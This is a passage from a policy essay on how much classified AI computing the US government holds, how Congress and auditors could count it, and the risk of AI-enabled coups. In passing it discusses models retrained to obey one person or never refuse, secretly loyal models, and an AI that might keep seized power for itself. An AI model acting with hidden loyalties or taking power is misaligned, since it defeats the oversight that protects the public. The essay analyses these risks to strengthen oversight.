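| What the group would need | How much data center computing it takes | Would a count of accelerators reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does the work of thousands of analysts and officials | A lot, in proportion to the work | Possibly |
| A secretly trained model better than any company's | Probably hundreds of thousands of accelerators | Very likely |
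| A company's best model before others have it | Little beyond what it takes to run the model | No |
| A model altered to obey one person or never refuse | Very little | No |
| Drones or robots that replace soldiers | Often little, because many weapons carry their own chips | No |

Suppose one accelerator could run ten AI agents, each as productive per hour as an office worker, and the agents ran 168 hours a week instead of 40. Then 10,000 accelerators, about 0.03 percent of American AI capacity, would do the work of 420,000 people. The figure of ten agents is invented, and people still have to catch current models' mistakes. Even so, the quality of the models is more likely than the number of chips to limit how far AI can replace officials.

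Altering a model takes even less computing. The largest cluster a customer can reserve in GovCloud has 512 chips, which would be more than enough to retrain many existing models to stop refusing orders. Secret loyalties also depend mainly on who can tamper with the training data or the weights. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee 2026) argues that defenders have structural advantages against this kind of tampering, though they still have work to do. Those defenses involve controlling who can edit a model, and counting chips would not strengthen them.

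Replacing soldiers is a separate problem, and the US military is still organizing for it, so for now anyone attempting a coup in Washington would still need a lot of human troops. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and two months later the Pentagon was setting deadlines to firm up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

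The plotters would also risk losing power to their own AI. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that they would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it, so a model with its own goals might keep the power for itself. This risk might deter careful plotters, but it makes any who ignore it more dangerous.

### Innocent reasons for secret capacity

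A government with no bad intentions still needs secure computers for secret data, and it has good reason not to describe them in detail. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a government contains a group planning to take power with AI. If all governments with such a group hide some capacity, and 95 percent of those without one do too, then discovering hidden capacity raises that chance to only about 1.05 percent.

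Suppose instead that the government refuses to tell even legislators with security clearances how much capacity it has. If 80 percent of governments with plotters would refuse and only 5 percent of others would, the chance that this government has plotters rises from 1 percent to about 14 percent. These percentages are invented, and 14 percent is far from proof. But while the need for secure machines explains why an agency would hide its sites and current workloads from the public, it does little to explain why the agency would hide its total capacity from legislators who already know its secret budget.

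State capacity could also protect the public from private companies. Five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. Without secure machines, a government would struggle to test these companies' models on secret information or use them to defend its networks. Anthropic's Glasswing program strengthened the cyber defenses of selected organizations before the company deployed a more dangerous model. The forum post *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* calls this a useful precedent, but objects that it let a few private actors decide who could prepare for threats that might be as serious as those from a hostile state. *The coup that arrived early*, a critical reading of the Davidson paper, similarly warns that institutions meant to prevent these dangers may be reproducing them.

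This is a good argument for public computing capacity, but it doesn't settle which officials should control that capacity. The executive branch controls classified machines in the United States. They might help a president restrain an AI company or, equally, avoid restraint by Congress. The public can't count on these machines as protection until Congress and the courts can find out how agencies use them.

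Buying from several companies spreads some of the power. The Defense Department already has several AI suppliers on its classified networks, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed agencies to revise their purchasing to quickly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors. Plotters would then have to avoid detection by cleared staff at several firms, any of whom might report them. But competition also makes a company that refuses a request easier to replace, as Anthropic found. Each cloud company knows only about its own classified machines, so only the government can easily calculate the total.

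The government's small share of computing is more reassuring. If the classified regions together hold at most 100,000 H100-equivalents, nobody is likely to be using them to train a secret model better than those of OpenAI, which had 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The best models in those regions would come from companies, which usually sell similar models to everyone else.

A small share of national computing capacity is much less reassuring about surveillance, which doesn't require better AI than everyone else has. A thousand accelerators, each reading 5,000 words a second, could read about 430 billion words a day, or more than 1,200 for every American. The reading speed is a rough assumption, and an agency would also need to collect the messages, but the example shows that a government's share of capacity is a poor measure of what it could do to its own citizens.

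### Dependence on companies

Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government's position is weaker than its budget suggests. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, where he and Horowitz assess NSPM-11 separately, Nguyen writes that national security agencies run on infrastructure they don't own, and that the United States is a major customer of a technology it cannot replicate or easily give up. A few companies could therefore gain leverage over decisions that belong to elected officials.

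NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure through their contracts that no company can disable an AI system the agencies depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year, but must report them to two of the president's advisers.

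These terms would make the government less vulnerable to a supplier, but they would also weaken one of the few outside obstacles to an unlawful order. The loss may be small in practice. Forethought notes that companies are badly placed to police government use, partly because contracts often forbid them to retain data. Still, the memorandum doesn't replace the company with another outside check. It makes commanders and agency heads, who answer to the president, responsible for lawful use. Nguyen asks who decides what is lawful when a company and the executive disagree, a question that remains unanswered.

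### What the overseers can see

Several bodies could investigate classified AI, but most of them routinely see money or reported uses, not machines.

| Overseer | Capacity | Spending | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress's intelligence committees | If they ask for it | Yes | What agencies report |
| Congress's defense committees | If they ask for it | Yes, with fewer details for some secret programs | What the department reports |
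| Inspectors general | Yes, unless the agency's head blocks the inquiry | Yes | Yes |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | At the Defense Department; much less at intelligence agencies | The same | The same |
| Pentagon's responsible AI office | Not its job | Not its job | Yes, as far as its staff allow |

The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed," so the committees have a strong claim to a full count of accelerators. But each committee has only a few dozen staff to oversee all intelligence work, including human spying and satellites. Budget documents describe programs and dollars, so a committee may not learn the number of accelerators unless it asks.

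For the most sensitive defense programs, the law lets the defense secretary give certain details only to the chair and the senior minority member of each of the four committees that oversee defense. A large computing cluster inside such a program could be legal and fully funded while only eight of the 535 members of Congress knew much about it.

Inspectors general formally have the best access, since they work inside the agencies and can demand records. But the defense secretary and the CIA director can each stop an inquiry on national security grounds, as long as they tell Congress. The president can also replace an inspector general. In January 2025, President Trump removed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

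GAO, Congress's audit agency, has already examined the Defense Department's cloud fees, and it could count the department's accelerators in the same way. Intelligence agencies are generally supposed to cooperate with GAO, but a 2011 directive lets them withhold information about core intelligence work and its funding, and the most secret machines are likely to be used for that work.

GAO's recent work suggests that the Pentagon's internal oversight is limited. In 2022 the department chose an office to oversee responsible use of AI, but by February 2026 that office had filled only three of its ten positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Even with a full staff, the office would oversee how the military uses AI, not how many chips it has.

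The rules for AI in national security systems are also unsettled. NSPM-11 canceled President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its attached guidance, which had required agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI every year. The White House gave officials until September 3, 2026 to issue a new governance policy with reporting requirements and a classified annex. A plan for giving national security agencies enough advanced computing, including new high-security facilities, was due the same day. None of the three documents appears to have become public by early December, though officials may have finished them in secret. The computing plan is probably the most useful for judging capacity, but NSPM-11 doesn't require officials to show it to Congress.

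Experts disagree about how much the change of memorandum matters. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes NSPM-11's references to constitutional rights as "lip service". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in the policy but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. His doubt would apply to any president's memorandum to some degree, because the people who enforce it work for the person who signed it.

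A companion memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), has the same limitation. It lets the Committee on National Security Systems, a body within the executive branch, order agencies to protect their systems from security threats. Such orders could help keep foreign hackers out of a classified cluster, but the memorandum was not written to catch authorized officials who misuse one.

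Oversight may become more active for political reasons. Field (2026) described a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. Forethought expects an opposition-controlled Congress to have more incentive to investigate. After the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms, Congress is likely to ask tougher questions in 2027.

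### Possible warning signs

Each of the signs below could appear in a perfectly healthy government.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help distinguish the two |
|---|---|---|
| The state's reserved share of computing rises | Agencies are adopting AI, or private construction has slowed | Whether lawmakers approved the growth and can match it to particular tasks |
| Officials get new models before anyone else | They are testing for dangers and fixing security flaws | Whether only testers use the models, and whether the head start gets longer |
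| The number of vendors falls | Some could not meet security rules or offered worse products | Whether the government dropped companies that refused particular uses |
| AI replaces analysts, lawyers or guards | The agency is saving money | Whether people who could refuse or report an unlawful order remain |
| Overseers lose access or staff | A reorganization, a leak or slow hiring | Whether another independent body gets the same access |

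A rise in the state's share of computing capacity is the easiest of these signs to misread. Industry capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so the state's capacity would have to grow even faster for its share to rise. Amazon's planned government expansion could cause that if the company built it quickly, even if agencies' aims stayed the same. Overseers need to know the amount of state capacity as well as the share, because if the share stays at 0.3 percent while the industry grows 2.6-fold, the state has 2.6 times as much computing as a year earlier.

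Early access may matter more, because it can create an advantage without new hardware. According to Forethought, a 2026 executive order gives parts of the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A month is a short time to plan anything as complicated as a coup. But if a company released a new model every 90 days and the government got each one the full 30 days early, officials would have a better model than those partners for a third of the year.

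Cybersecurity is a good reason for a head start, since defenders need time to repair the flaws a new model can find. Congress could test that explanation by asking for the list of users and the tasks they ran, though it may not get a full answer. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticized its strategy as "ad-hoc."

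The number of vendors can be a misleading measure of whether power is spreading. The Defense Department gained suppliers in 2026 even as it excluded Anthropic after the dispute over usage limits. A better measure would be how many suppliers have contracts that let them refuse some uses, and whether any has refused and kept its government business.

### Telling lawmakers, or telling the public later

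A bipartisan bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report confidentially to the Pentagon about military AI, as Vincent (2026) explained in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The companies would have to disclose who can access their model weights and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted on their own. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate, and report incidents such as the theft of weights within 72 hours. The Pentagon could then supervise its suppliers better, but Congress would learn little about the Pentagon itself.

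Congress could use the same method for computing capacity. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle could certify to the intelligence and defense committees every 90 days how many accelerators they have in classified regions and how many hours agencies used them. The committees could then add up the total without relying on the agencies. Congress would have to require these reports by law, because a company can't hand over classified figures on its own initiative. A president might challenge such a law in court.

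People who receive a confidential report may be unable to act on it. After a secret briefing on NSA surveillance in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't fully evaluate the program because he couldn't consult his staff or a lawyer. The public learned of the program only when the *New York Times* reported it in 2005. A useful reporting law would therefore let cleared technical staff see the figures too. Forethought also proposes giving GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security and making it easier for whistleblowers to talk to Congress.

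Delayed publication would inform everyone, but probably too late to serve as a warning. Suppose the government had 50,000 H100-equivalents in classified regions at the end of 2026 and published that figure two years later. By then it would have about 340,000 if its capacity had grown as fast as the industry's recently has. The old figure would still help check what officials had told Congress, and officials who knew it would be published might be more careful.

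A published range could be more current, because an enemy would learn less from it. The government could announce each year whether its classified capacity was below 10,000 H100-equivalents, between 10,000 and 100,000, between 100,000 and 1 million, or above that. A move into a higher band would give the public and most members of Congress a reason to ask questions. But the bands are so wide that capacity could grow ninefold, from 11,000 to 99,000, without any change in the announcement.

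The best arrangement is probably to give the committees exact, current figures and everyone else a yearly range. These figures would not show what the machines were doing. For that, Forethought wants agencies to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and have software flag suspicious behavior to an oversight body, such as a court or a congressional committee. If a plot needed few machines, logs would reveal far more about it than a chip count would. But logs would also be far more sensitive, and the overseers would have to make sure no one could switch the logging off.

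The annual defense bill is the most likely place for such rules, since Congress passes one every year. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026). The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to use the bill to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. Nguyen wants Congress to fund more computing and to put NSPM-11's accountability measures and its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, but doesn't propose a count of computing capacity.

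Congress would also need a way to check any count it received. Auditors with security clearances could compare the companies' figures with the agencies' invoices and the electricity each site uses. At 500 accelerators per megawatt, 20,000 accelerators need about 40 megawatts. If a site reported 20,000 accelerators but used 100 megawatts, the auditors would ask what was using the other 60 megawatts. It might well be ordinary servers and storage.
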